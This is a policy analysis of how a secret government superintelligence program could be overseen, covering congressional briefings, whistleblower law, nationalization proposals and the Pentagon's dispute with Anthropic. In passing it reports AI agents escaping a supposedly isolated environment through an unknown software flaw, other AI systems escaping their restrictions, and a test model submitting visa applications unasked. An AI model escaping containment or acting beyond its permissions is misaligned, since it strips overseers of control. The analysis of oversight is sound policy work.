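The intelligence agencies answer to two other committees, one in each house of Congress. Congress created these committees after the scandals of the 1970s, and the president must keep them "fully and currently informed". For covert action, the president can limit notice to the leaders of the two committees and of the two houses, known as the Gang of Eight. Covert action means secretly influencing events abroad, so training an AI system would probably not qualify. But presidents have used similarly small briefings for other programs. Congress still gets far more information under these rules than it had about the Manhattan Project for most of the war.

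These briefings can be almost useless to the people who receive them. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, was briefed on the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance of Americans. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities", because he could not consult his staff or a lawyer. He wrote the letter by hand because he could not show the matter to a typist. The public learned of the surveillance from the *New York Times* more than two years later.

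Rockefeller was dealing with phone calls and e-mails, which a senator can understand fairly well without help. To judge whether a new AI model was hiding its abilities, a senator would need technical staff and probably outside researchers. Briefing eight people would prove that Congress had been told but give it no real way to spot a mistake.

Inspectors general are better placed than outsiders to find a classified superintelligence program. They work inside the agencies, can read classified files and interview staff, and report to Congress as well as to the head of the agency. But the secretary of defense can cite national security to stop the Pentagon's inspector general from pursuing an investigation, as long as he explains why to Congress. The president can also remove inspectors general. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night, including the Pentagon's, without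 giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

### Courts, reporters and people inside

A coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Even a weak lawsuit can produce valuable evidence if it lasts long enough for the judge to order the companies to hand over internal documents.

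The federal government can resist such an order by claiming that the evidence is a state secret. The Supreme Court accepted this claim in 1953, in a case brought by the widows of three civilian engineers killed in a bomber crash. The Air Force had refused to release the accident report, arguing that it would reveal secret equipment. About fifty years later, one engineer's daughter found a declassified copy. It contained hardly anything about the equipment but a good deal about an engine fire and neglected maintenance. A court later declined to reopen the case. A secret AI program could withhold evidence of carelessness in the same way, and its officials might sincerely believe they were protecting the country.

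The Freedom of Information Act gives outsiders limited help in either sector. Anyone can request a federal agency's records, but the agency can withhold classified ones and may refuse even to confirm that they exist. Private companies aren't subject to the act. A classified program run by a contractor would be about as closed to such requests as OpenAI is now.

Securities filings would still reveal a little. In July 2025 Lockheed Martin told investors that it had lost another $950 million on a classified aeronautics program, but not what it was building or whether it was dangerous.

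The largest loss would be employees' freedom to speak. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Some former colleagues publicly agreed with parts of what he said, and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for slower development. Sharma and Monalisa argue in an opinion piece about Coxon that the public should not have to depend on employees to learn that something is going wrong. They are right, but employees are one of the few sources the public has while the laws remain this weak.

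These employees have patchy protection. SB 53 forbids companies from punishing those who report a catastrophic risk, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group it covers. The law now protects mainly the staff responsible for managing such risks. An engineer in another department who noticed something alarming might have to rely on general employment law.

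Someone in a classified program can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who can pass it to the intelligence committees, but taking it to a reporter is a crime. Thomas Drake, a senior official at the National Security Agency, first complained through official channels about a wasteful surveillance project, and later talked to a newspaper. In 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, and he faced up to 35 years in prison. The case collapsed the following year and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, but he had already lost his career. Coxon, by contrast, risked his job and his shares. Many people who would accept that risk would not accept prison, and anyone imprisoned would have trouble explaining the problem to others.

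### Where the laws stop

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity", so the exemption covers private contractors as well as ministries. A company that sold a model to both the public and an army would still have to follow the rules for the public version. If stigma or a ban ended its public sales, only the exempt military work would remain.

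The exclusion refers to AI systems, while the Act regulates the general-purpose models underneath them in separate articles, so a lawyer could argue that a model built only for an army remains covered. But the duties on models begin when a company puts one on the market, which may never happen with a secret military model.

SB 53's exclusions are narrower than Europe's but could have much the same effect. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out the "lawful activity of the federal government". Companies can black out parts of their published documents to protect national security. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, so an agency that wanted secrecy could write it into the contract.

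The Constitution would exempt a government laboratory from state laws even if the states had written no exceptions. A state can't regulate a federal agency unless Congress allows it, so California, New York and Illinois couldn't demand a safety report from the National Security Agency. Frontier developers that moved into classified work would no longer be covered by the only American laws that now require them to publish anything about catastrophic risk.

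### Kokotajlo's case against secret training

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. In the 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical*, he argues that secrecy makes it more likely that people will lose control of the AI, or that a few people will use it to take control of everyone else. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task, which is slightly less than superintelligence.

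Kokotajlo expects the company that first builds such a system to keep it quiet for months while using it to speed up its own research. Only a small group inside the company will know how capable the system is, and that group will have to judge whether it has the goals they tried to give it. The evidence will probably be hard to interpret, and the group will be in a hurry, worried about rivals, and reluctant to conclude that years of their own work have gone wrong. Many outside researchers could look for flaws in the group's reasoning, but they won't know there is anything to check.

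Kokotajlo argues that if the same small group does keep control of the system, its members will decide whose orders the system follows. They could use its advice to outmaneuver competitors, regulators and elected officials, and nobody could organize against them without knowing what they had. A president who knew the secret could outmaneuver Congress in the same way. He therefore wants developers to tell the public what their best systems can do, what goals they have tried to give them, and why they believe the systems are safe.

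The Hugging Face investigation supports the first half of the argument. Researchers outside OpenAI read the transcripts and corrected the popular explanation of the agents' goals. The work took only a few weeks, and OpenAI could have prevented it by refusing. There is less evidence for the second half because nobody yet has a system powerful enough to help them seize a government.

More reviewers would help only if the people in charge listened to them. Openness could also help rivals catch up, and a company that thought its rivals were close behind might take fewer precautions. Kokotajlo's proposal limits this risk, because a company can publish its reasons for thinking a model safe without publishing the model. But a good explanation of why a model behaves well may reveal something about how its developers trained it.

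Critics of stigma could use Kokotajlo's essay to argue that classified programs are relatively dangerous, but he is writing mainly about the secrecy of private companies. If OpenAI's most capable model is already secret, moving it to an agency raises the danger only by the secrecy that classification adds, which is mostly the threat of prison for people who talk and the loss of lawsuits that might force documents into the open. Both matter a great deal in *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote with four colleagues. In it, a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo showing that the leading company's AI is probably working against its makers, and the public outcry brings in government overseers. The story is fictional, so it shows how much he thinks might depend on a leak, not whether a leak would actually help.

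### What a government can demand

A government running a program can order tests that METR has to request. It can interview every employee, keep every transcript, run the model as often as it likes and stop the work until it has an answer. It also has information that private evaluators are not allowed to see. Anthropic turned to nuclear specialists at the Energy Department to test whether its models could help someone build a nuclear weapon, because the people who can recognize a dangerously correct answer need clearances.

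Classification could also improve security. OpenAI's agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. A classified laboratory could keep its computers on a network with no internet connection and search everyone who came in. Such networks are safer but can still be breached. In 2008 a malicious program got into the American military's classified networks, apparently on a USB drive that someone had plugged into a laptop.

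This is a strong reply to Kokotajlo for someone who fears an accident more than tyranny. Ten cleared experts with complete access might find a problem that a thousand outsiders with a system card would miss. But they would have to be independent of the managers and looking for the right problem. OpenAI had every legal right to test the agents that escaped from it, but its staff did not find out about the escape for a week.

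Governments also don't need to classify or own the work to use these powers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at private power plants and publishes their reports. Congress could give inspectors the same access to frontier developers, and they could hold clearances for the few tests that require secrets. So far the federal government has chosen a voluntary review of new models, which Trump ordered in June 2026. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government has not made the rules public.

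A classified program could also have independent inspectors. In 1988, after decades of secrecy and pollution at sites such as Hanford, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to examine the plants that make nuclear weapons. Its staff hold clearances and do not work for the Energy Department, which runs the plants. The board publishes most of its recommendations, and the secretary of energy must respond to them but can reject them. In 2018 the department issued an order restricting the board's access to the department's sites and staff, and Congress then changed the law to protect that access.

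## How close is the United States to a government-run program, and is stigma the reason?

In early December 2026 the United States had no publicly known government program to build superintelligence. Federal officials buy AI from the frontier developers, review some of their models and talk about the government owning shares in the companies, but private managers still decide what to train and when. But officials have become much more involved since 2024, which anyone who expects stigma to push the work into secret programs could cite as an early sign.

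If officials want more control over AI because they fear China, they would want it even if nobody had ever condemned OpenAI. In that case, their interest would not be a sign that stigma is pushing work into government, and a classified program that grew out of that fear would not count as displaced work.

### Control without ownership

Nationalization means the state takes ownership or full control of AI companies or frontier development. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, argued in their 2024 paper *Soft Nationalization* that the US government probably wouldn't go that far. Buying or seizing the companies would be expensive and invite lawsuits, and it could drive away the people who make them valuable. Cheng and Katzke expected officials to tighten control gradually as they grew more worried about national security, while the companies stayed privately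 owned. Officials could use contracts, export rules, security requirements for staff, government observers or a government stake in the companies.

This has been a good forecast so far, but it is hard to prove wrong. Boeing depends on defense contracts and needs federal approval for its airliners, but few people would call it nationalized. It is more useful to call a program the government's if an official decides what the next big training run is for, regardless of who owns the shares. If the company makes that decision, the program is private, even if the company has to follow some rules.

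Under the executive order that governs official secrets, the government can classify information only if it owns, controls or produced that information, or had someone produce it. An official can't simply classify a model that OpenAI trained with its own money. Information about nuclear weapons is an exception, because the law treats it as secret from the start. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is another, since it lets the government forbid an inventor to disclose an invention described in a patent application, but a company can train a model without applying for a patent. Private AI work therefore ordinarily becomes classified through a government contract, which the company has to sign.

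### The proposals that came from rivalry with China

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the government would be running an AGI project, which he called "The Project", by 2027 or 2028. "No startup can handle superintelligence," he wrote. He thought the leading laboratories and cloud providers might join a venture with the government more or less voluntarily, much as Lockheed Martin works for the Pentagon, and he didn't expect the state to buy them. He thought the core researchers would move to a secure site.

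The Project is the closest match to the classified program that critics of stigma fear, but Aschenbrenner expected it for reasons unrelated to stigma. He thought superintelligence would decide the military balance, that China would steal it from any company with ordinary security, and that elected leaders would not leave such power to a CEO. He also thought a government chain of command would be safer. He said his main claim was a prediction, not a recommendation, though he plainly preferred The Project to the alternatives he could see.

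In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission wanted Congress to give long-term contracts to AI, cloud and data center companies, not create an Army laboratory, and wanted the Pentagon to give the companies' supplies its highest priority rating. The companies would have kept their property, and the recommendation did not specify that the work would be secret. The commission recommended the program because of China, but offered little evidence that China was running a comparable one.

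Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a consulting firm that advises the government on AI risk, took up the same idea in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). They focused more on protecting a national project than on who should own it. They warned that China could steal models from American data centers or disable them with cheap attacks. They also wanted ways to contain an AI that its makers could not control, and checks on the officials in charge. A project that met their standards would have to be largely classified.

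All three documents appeared before the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Public warnings about AI had circulated since 2023, so alarm may still have influenced them. But none of them argues that the state should step in because companies had become too disreputable to continue. If The Project had started in 2025, it would have been a classified program that stigma did not cause.

### The proposals that came from fear or anger

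Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced models to submit them to an Energy Department testing program before release, and would fine a company at least $1 million a day for refusing. The bill would not nationalize anything, though some people have described it as a nationalization bill. It would require the program to draw up options for oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case superintelligence seems likely to arise.

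The bill is relevant because its sponsors were worried about the technology itself. The risks it lists include loss of control and AI systems that deceive their operators. It also calls for "classified testing", so some of what the government learned would be secret even if development stayed with the companies. The bill is the clearest link in any official text between fear of superintelligence and state control. But its options are for "preventing or managing" superintelligence, and a government that nationalized a laboratory to prevent superintelligence would presumably shut that work down.

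Senator Sanders proposed his public fund of AI company stock in June 2026 to share the wealth, and the plan has no provision for secret work. Three months later he introduced his bill to ban superintelligence. He evidently doesn't see public ownership as a way for the government to build superintelligence itself.

In October, Spencer Ackerman, a journalist best known for criticizing the War on Terror, made a more sweeping demand in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). He calls AI a "weapon of mass destruction" that is too dangerous to leave to "oligarchs". He opens by attacking Anthropic for suggesting that regulators should block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. His article is a real example of condemnation leading to a call for nationalization, driven by both anger at the owners and fear of the product.

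This example is also slightly awkward for the critics of stigma, because Ackerman has spent much of his career exposing secret programs and is unlikely to support another one. But if AI is a weapon of mass destruction, as he claims, a government that took his advice would have an obvious reason to guard it as it guards nuclear weapons, and he couldn't choose how the Pentagon would run the laboratories once it had them.

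### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The most aggressive move toward state control came from a dispute about how the military could use an existing model. In early 2026, when Anthropic's Claude was already running on classified networks, the Pentagon demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the end of the week to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would use the Defense Production Act to force it to cooperate or label it a supply-chain risk, which would keep it out of defense work.

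Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the threats were contradictory, since one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other treated Anthropic as a danger to it. Anthropic did not give in. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon applied the supply-chain designation, which is meant for suppliers that a foreign enemy might use for sabotage. Anthropic sued. In March, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures before her, finding that the government was probably punishing the company for its public stance. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law.

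Anthropic owned Claude throughout. The military used versions built for national security customers, but Anthropic developed them as part of the same family of models it sold to the public. An army can run Claude on a closed network and keep its operations secret without having a hidden research program, though people who discuss the militarization of AI often treat secret use and secret development as the same thing.

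Nobody in this dispute was responding to a stigma on superintelligence. The Pentagon wanted more access, and Anthropic objected to particular uses on moral grounds. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of Trump's order, so the result resembled Project Maven, in which one private contractor replaced another. The government also condemned Anthropic as a security risk, which pushed a frontier developer out of classified work.

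### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. The act is best known for letting the president make companies accept defense orders and fill them ahead of commercial ones. Officials rate each order, and those with the top rating go first. A company that willfully disobeys can be fined up to $10,000, and the people responsible can go to prison for up to a year. In some circumstances the president can also allocate scarce materials.

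Other parts of the act let the government lend money to manufacturers, promise to buy their output, or demand information. President Biden used that last power in 2023 to order developers to report their largest training runs. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

The Defense Production Act doesn't let a president take over a company. The 1950 version included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953. In 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, without using the act, and the Supreme Court made him give them back. A president who wanted to nationalize OpenAI would almost certainly need a new law or a willing seller.

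Lawyers disagree about what the act could have forced Anthropic to do. An order to serve the Pentagon ahead of other customers would have been easy to justify, but the Pentagon already had the service and wanted it on different terms. The Commerce Department's regulations normally let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that its limits on use were regular terms, and that a Claude retrained without its safeguards was a product it had never sold.

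The government could have replied that Claude with fewer contractual limits is the same product, and that the Commerce Department can override its own exceptions. Retraining the model would have raised a harder question, because Anthropic could have argued that Claude's values are expression and that the First Amendment stops officials from dictating them. No court has settled these questions because the Pentagon never carried out the threat.

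The regulations also usually let a supplier refuse an order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. A frontier developer's most capable model may well fit that description. The Defense Production Act is therefore weakest for the unreleased models that a government worried about superintelligence would most want to control, unless the Commerce Department waives this exception.

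In November 2026, the *Washington Post* reported that Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had discussed threatening Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, with the act. They supposedly wanted its board to bring back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive. An unnamed official said the government could use the law to make Nvidia shift production to military projects, which would cut its profits. The Pentagon said the discussions "never happened" (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned.

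If the *Post* is right, officials saw a law about filling defense orders as a way to choose a company's chief executive. They could hardly have defended that purpose in court, but a threat can work without going to court. This supports Cheng and Katzke's view that the government can get much of what it wants without owning anything. The motive was again rivalry, since Trump thought Huang's absence would help China.

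### Buying, testing and blocking models

The government program that sounds most like a new Manhattan Project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump ordered in November 2025. The order itself compares the two. The Energy Department leads the mission and is building a platform that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers with AI agents and the government's scientific data, TRT World reported. The department had 90 days to list the computing power available to it, including what it might get through partnerships with companies, and 120 days to choose the first datasets and models.

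The Genesis Mission's stated aim is to speed up scientific discovery by applying AI to physics, energy and medicine. Its stated goals don't include building a machine that outperforms people at everything. The government would own much of the platform, and the parts that involve nuclear weapons may well be secret. But the program comes from the Department of Energy, which inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories and has used supercomputers for secret work for decades. Condemnation of OpenAI played no visible part in the program's creation.

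In June 2026 Trump signed two directives on advanced AI. One was the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which created the voluntary review of new models. The government has kept the review's rules private. The order also calls for a joint effort with AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure to find software flaws and distribute patches. It directs officials to look for grant money for AI tools that detect such flaws and to hire more cybersecurity specialists. The order responds to a dangerous AI capability, but it treats the companies as partners.

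The other directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), covers military and intelligence use of AI and is addressed to 15 officials, including the heads of the CIA and the FBI. It tells agencies to adopt AI faster and to adapt "the best commercial and open-source technologies", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Agencies must also make sure the systems they use are steerable and controllable. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) adds that agencies must help protect frontier models and data centers from foreign theft.

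The memorandum also orders the Pentagon to speed up its purchases of advanced models from several vendors, plan for secure computing, and update its policy on autonomous weapons, as Rocco explains in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. Using several vendors makes sense after the quarrel with Anthropic, since it leaves the department less dependent on any one supplier. The order to buy faster is also good evidence against displacement, because an administration that planned to build its own frontier models in secret would have less need to hurry companies through procurement. Part of the memorandum's purpose could be in a classified annex, but the public part describes the government as a customer of AI companies.

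Officials also used an export-control order in 2026 to suspend Fable 5, one of Anthropic's Claude models, stopping it from reaching users. Export-control law is meant to protect national security and foreign policy, mostly by keeping sensitive technology from foreign buyers, and officials can use it regardless of public opinion of the company. The order left the model with Anthropic. If officials can block a model they consider dangerous without owning the company, they have one less reason to nationalize it.

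### Washington as a shareholder

The federal government held stakes in 41 private businesses by late November 2026, from small mining firms to the chipmaker Intel, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (2026). The government took 9.9% of Intel in August 2025 to support domestic chip production and give taxpayers a return on the money they had put in. The day after Nvidia reinstated Huang, Trump said he had thought about taking a stake in Nvidia too and that it was "probably not too late", as Mint reported in *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026).

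The two parties have come closest to each other on government shareholding. In July, Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) mocked Trump's supporters for handing the government shares in private companies after years of calling Democrats socialists. Sanders wants stakes so that the public shares the wealth and gets a vote, while Trump talks mainly about China and a good return.

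OpenAI's Sam Altman also discussed offering the government 5% of his company, and suggested that other leading developers put similar stakes into a public fund so that Americans would share in AI's growth, according to Mint's account of reports from July. Altman may have been trying to make his industry less unpopular, and 5% is much less than the 50% Sanders had proposed a month earlier. If so, public hostility pushed a frontier developer toward the state, but toward a public fund rather than a classified program.

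A minority stake gives a government little control over a company. The government agreed not to take a seat on Intel's board, and it could not order Intel to build a secret product by voting its shares. Ownership also tends to create records, because a listed company has to disclose its largest shareholders. A government that wanted to hide an AI program would do better with a contract.

### The Super Intelligence Force

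On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the government's new name for AI, which Trump had made official five days earlier in Executive Order 14434. The name alone therefore doesn't show that the force is a classified program to build superintelligence.

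The force is a task force that coordinates policy. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) reports that it will not be a research laboratory. Trump had said in September that he would model it on the Space Force, a branch of the military, but so far it resembles the Space Force mostly in name. Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer with no background in the technology industry. His fellow leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office, and the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

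Clayton gave rivalry as the reason for the task force, telling the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high." But the announcement also followed several incidents in which OpenAI's systems escaped their restrictions, and voters were pressing lawmakers to slow AI down, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Public alarm probably helped persuade Trump that he needed a task force of some kind, but it did not persuade him to slow the companies down, let alone replace them.

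The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. Counting from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) says the 120 days began when the force adopted its charter on 15 October, which would make the report due on 12 February. At that first meeting, the leaders commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of models. They did not discuss new laws or rules. Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

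Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is building a system through which companies will warn the government about breaches and other failures. This may be the part of the force's work that matters most for secrecy. A warning could become classified once a Pentagon official receives it, so the public might learn less about the next Hugging Face attack even if development stays in private data centers. Companies could still tell the public themselves, unless officials persuaded them not to.

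Since October the government has expanded its coordination on AI but has not created a laboratory. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will organize prosecutions over the misuse of AI and work with Clayton's group. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that its instructions include advising on proposals that promote AI "without burdensome regulation". On 3 December officials met the six companies that had signed the White House Accord. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, and they aim to have board committees review their compliance by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines suggest that the government does not expect to absorb the companies.

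### Thierer's case against state control

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes both state ownership and central management of AI in the United States. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that every major technological revolution leads to calls for sweeping political control, especially when it involves information and communications. He writes that people justify these calls by citing safety, security, jobs or the sharing of wealth.

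His history partly supports the view that stigma isn't the cause. If people call for state control of every powerful technology, they would have called for state control of AI even without a campaign against superintelligence. The American telephone system, which carried no stigma, is a good example. In August 1918, during the First World War, the government openly put the country's telephone and telegraph companies under the Post Office. The postmaster general had long wanted the government to own the wires, and the war gave him the chance. Congress returned the companies to private control in 1919, after a year of higher rates and labor trouble.

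Thierer is less convincing when he treats the arguments for control as always the same. An engineer who warns that nobody can control a superintelligence is making a claim that nobody could sensibly have made about telephones. If the claim is true, a history of exaggerated fears about other machines doesn't make AI safe. Thierer's argument also applies to government control short of nationalization. The threat against Anthropic involved no change of ownership, but a government that can dictate what a company's model will do has gained much of the control he warns about.

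### How many of these moves followed from condemnation?

The table sorts the proposals and acts by owner, secrecy and the reasons people gave for them. The last column is a judgment about whether condemnation of AI or its makers was an important cause.

| Proposal or act | Who would own the frontier work | Classified? | Main reason given | Caused by condemnation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's "The Project" (2024) | Companies, in a venture with the state | Yes | Rivalry with China | No |
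| US-China commission's program (2024) | Companies under contract | Not specified | Rivalry with China | No |
| Gladstone AI's project (2025) | Not settled | Largely | Chinese spying, loss of control | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Companies, with nationalization as an option | Some testing | Fear of the technology | Partly |
| Sanders's fund (2026) | Half public | No | Sharing wealth | Yes |
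| Ackerman's call (2026) | The state | Not specified | Fear of AI and distrust of its owners | Yes |
| Genesis Mission (2025) | The state runs a science platform; companies keep their models | Perhaps in part | Scientific leadership | No |
| Pentagon's threats to Anthropic (2026) | Anthropic | Military use only | Military access | No |
| Model-review order (2026) | Companies | Rules not public | Security | Little sign of it |
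| Military AI memorandum (2026) | Companies | Some uses | Military access | No |
| Suspension of Fable 5 (2026) | Anthropic | No | National security | No |
| Federal shareholdings (2025–26) | Mostly private | No | Chip supply, China, financial return | Mostly no |
| Super Intelligence Force (2026) | Companies | Perhaps incident reports | Rivalry with China | Partly |

Condemnation was a clear cause of two of the 13 government actions and proposals, both proposals that nobody has enacted. It was a partial cause of two more, a bill and a task force. The other nine would probably have happened without it. Of the seven things the government did, only the Super Intelligence Force owes much to public alarm, and it doesn't build AI.

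This count relies mostly on what people said, and an official who wants control of a company for other reasons may talk about China because that persuades Congress. But officials' actions fit their statements fairly well. The Pentagon demanded broader use of Claude, the memorandum speeds up purchases and protects models from theft, and the government took a stake in Intel, a struggling American chipmaker. It would be odd for officials who were secretly reacting to public disgust with the AI companies to keep trying to buy more from them.

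Condemnation could also make a government takeover easier without being the reason for it. Few voters would defend the shareholders of a company they despised, so a president who wanted control for military reasons would face less opposition. By late 2026, some politicians in both parties were willing to accept a large government role, though for very different reasons. A campaign against "oligarchs" would probably help such a coalition more than one arguing that nobody could control superintelligence.

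Officials wanted more control of AI before the campaign against superintelligence became prominent, so if a classified program appears in 2027, most of its work would probably have happened anyway, which lowers the displacement share. But the same officials have shown that they want what the companies are making, and they have contracts, secure networks and a willingness to make threats. If stigma ever forced a frontier developer to close, they would be quick to make offers to its staff, which raises the share.

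Nobody can yet measure what share of the private development stopped by stigma would move into classified programs, because stigma has stopped almost none. Anthropic could hardly have held such a large stock sale in November if respectable investors had been avoiding it. Evidence of a move would be a developer losing investors, customers or staff because of public disgust and then signing a contract to train models in secret. A ban that exempted the Pentagon would also be a warning. By early December 2026, neither had happened publicly.

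## Would a secret state program be slower, and could it stay secret?

The evidence that a secret state program would be slower is good for a program that starts from nothing and much weaker for one that takes over a working company. If stigma closed a frontier developer, officials could make offers to its staff within days but might need years to build anything with them. Some people who dismiss the fear of secret programs expect governments to be so slow that moving the work there would delay it. Others doubt that anyone could hide such a large project, but that depends on whether officials want to hide that it exists or only what it is doing.

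### Chips and money

Pilz and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that governments and universities' share of the world's AI supercomputing power fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025, while companies' share rose from less than 40% to about 80%. The true shift may be larger, since companies publish less about their machines than public owners do.

The American government is buying more computers, but they are smaller than the ones companies are building. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced Solstice, a computer with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. A machine of that size might need around 200 megawatts, including cooling. The research group Epoch AI put xAI's Colossus 2 data center at about 946 megawatts in September 2026, nearly five times as much. Solstice is also meant for scientists in many fields,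 while xAI can devote Colossus 2 to its own models.

Officials have underestimated the cost too. In May 2025 a member of the US-China commission estimated that its proposed "Manhattan Project-like program" would need $10 billion to $30 billion over several years, according to The Washington Times (2025). Anthropic alone must pay $69.8 billion within 12 months, mostly for computing. Much of that computing will serve customers, and a secret program would have none, so it could manage with less. But the administration requested about $115 billion for all American intelligence work in fiscal 2026, so an intelligence agency could not come close to a frontier developer's spending without a large and noticeable budget increase.

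These figures cover only the computers the state owns, and Pilz and colleagues point out that public bodies can also rent private supercomputers through cloud services. Security might be a bigger obstacle than ownership. The Gladstone AI report *America's Superintelligence Project* argues that a national project built from existing parts could bring Chinese sabotage into its data centers, and that moving the supply chain to the United States would take years. A program that used only trusted parts would therefore be slow, while one that used the companies' existing data centers could start quickly but would be easier for China to spy on.

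### Twelve years to deliver a weapon

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reports in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that the Pentagon's major weapons programs expect to take just over 12 years on average from start to first usable version. The 43 programs that have already delivered a usable version took about 11 years. GAO thinks the average will probably rise, because some programs have postponed important milestones without changing their delivery dates.

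Most of these programs build ships, aircraft and missiles, but the Pentagon has also struggled with software. The Air Force had spent 13 years and more than $7 billion on a new control system for GPS satellites when its acquisition chief recommended canceling it in late 2025. The Pentagon has a faster route that is supposed to take five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programs that took it started with technology that wasn't ready, and some finished without producing anything soldiers could use. A superintelligence program would start with even less mature technology, since nobody knows how to build superintelligence yet.

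GAO blames much of the delay on locking in a weapon's requirements years in advance, which can leave the military with something already obsolete. That practice would be especially damaging in AI, where the best model one year can look weak the next. In a separate report in June, GAO contrasted the Pentagon with leading commercial companies, which review their plans regularly and spend more only as a product shows progress.

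### Pay, citizenship and clearances

Most federal salaries are capped just below $200,000 a year. OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. A program could avoid the federal pay scale by hiring through a contractor, as the nuclear weapons laboratories do. But under many contracts the government reimburses a salary only up to a limit, about $670,000 in 2025, and the contractor would have to pay the rest.

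If stigma succeeded, the pay gap between government and private labs would shrink, because investors would no longer be bidding for researchers. A federal salary is low compared with an offer from OpenAI, but it would look quite good to a researcher whose employer had just closed.

Citizenship is a harder problem. Only American citizens can normally get a security clearance, and the exceptions for foreigners with rare skills don't extend to top-secret material. The think tank MacroPolo found that 37% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in the United States and 38% in China. Many researchers from abroad have since become citizens, so a citizenship rule would exclude fewer people than these numbers suggest, but having relatives in China can still delay or block a clearance.

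AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* reports that background checks can take months or years. An agency that took over a frontier developer would have to either shut out much of the team until the checks were finished or let people work on secret material before they were cleared.

### What secrecy did to wartime inventors

Secrecy might slow research even when the money and people are in place. The best measurement of this comes from the Second World War, when the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep their inventions secret. The economist Daniel Gross studied about 11,000 of these orders in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019). An order stopped the patent application and barred the inventor from describing the invention publicly or applying abroad. Officials issued the orders most heavily in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials,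 and lifted nearly all of them when the war ended.

Because the patents later became public, Gross could compare secret inventions with open ones, and companies that had received many secrecy orders with those that had received few. Companies shifted their patenting away from fields where the government had imposed secrecy, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Secrecy also made inventions harder to sell, and later inventors built on them less. The orders do seem to have kept the technology out of public view, as officials wanted.

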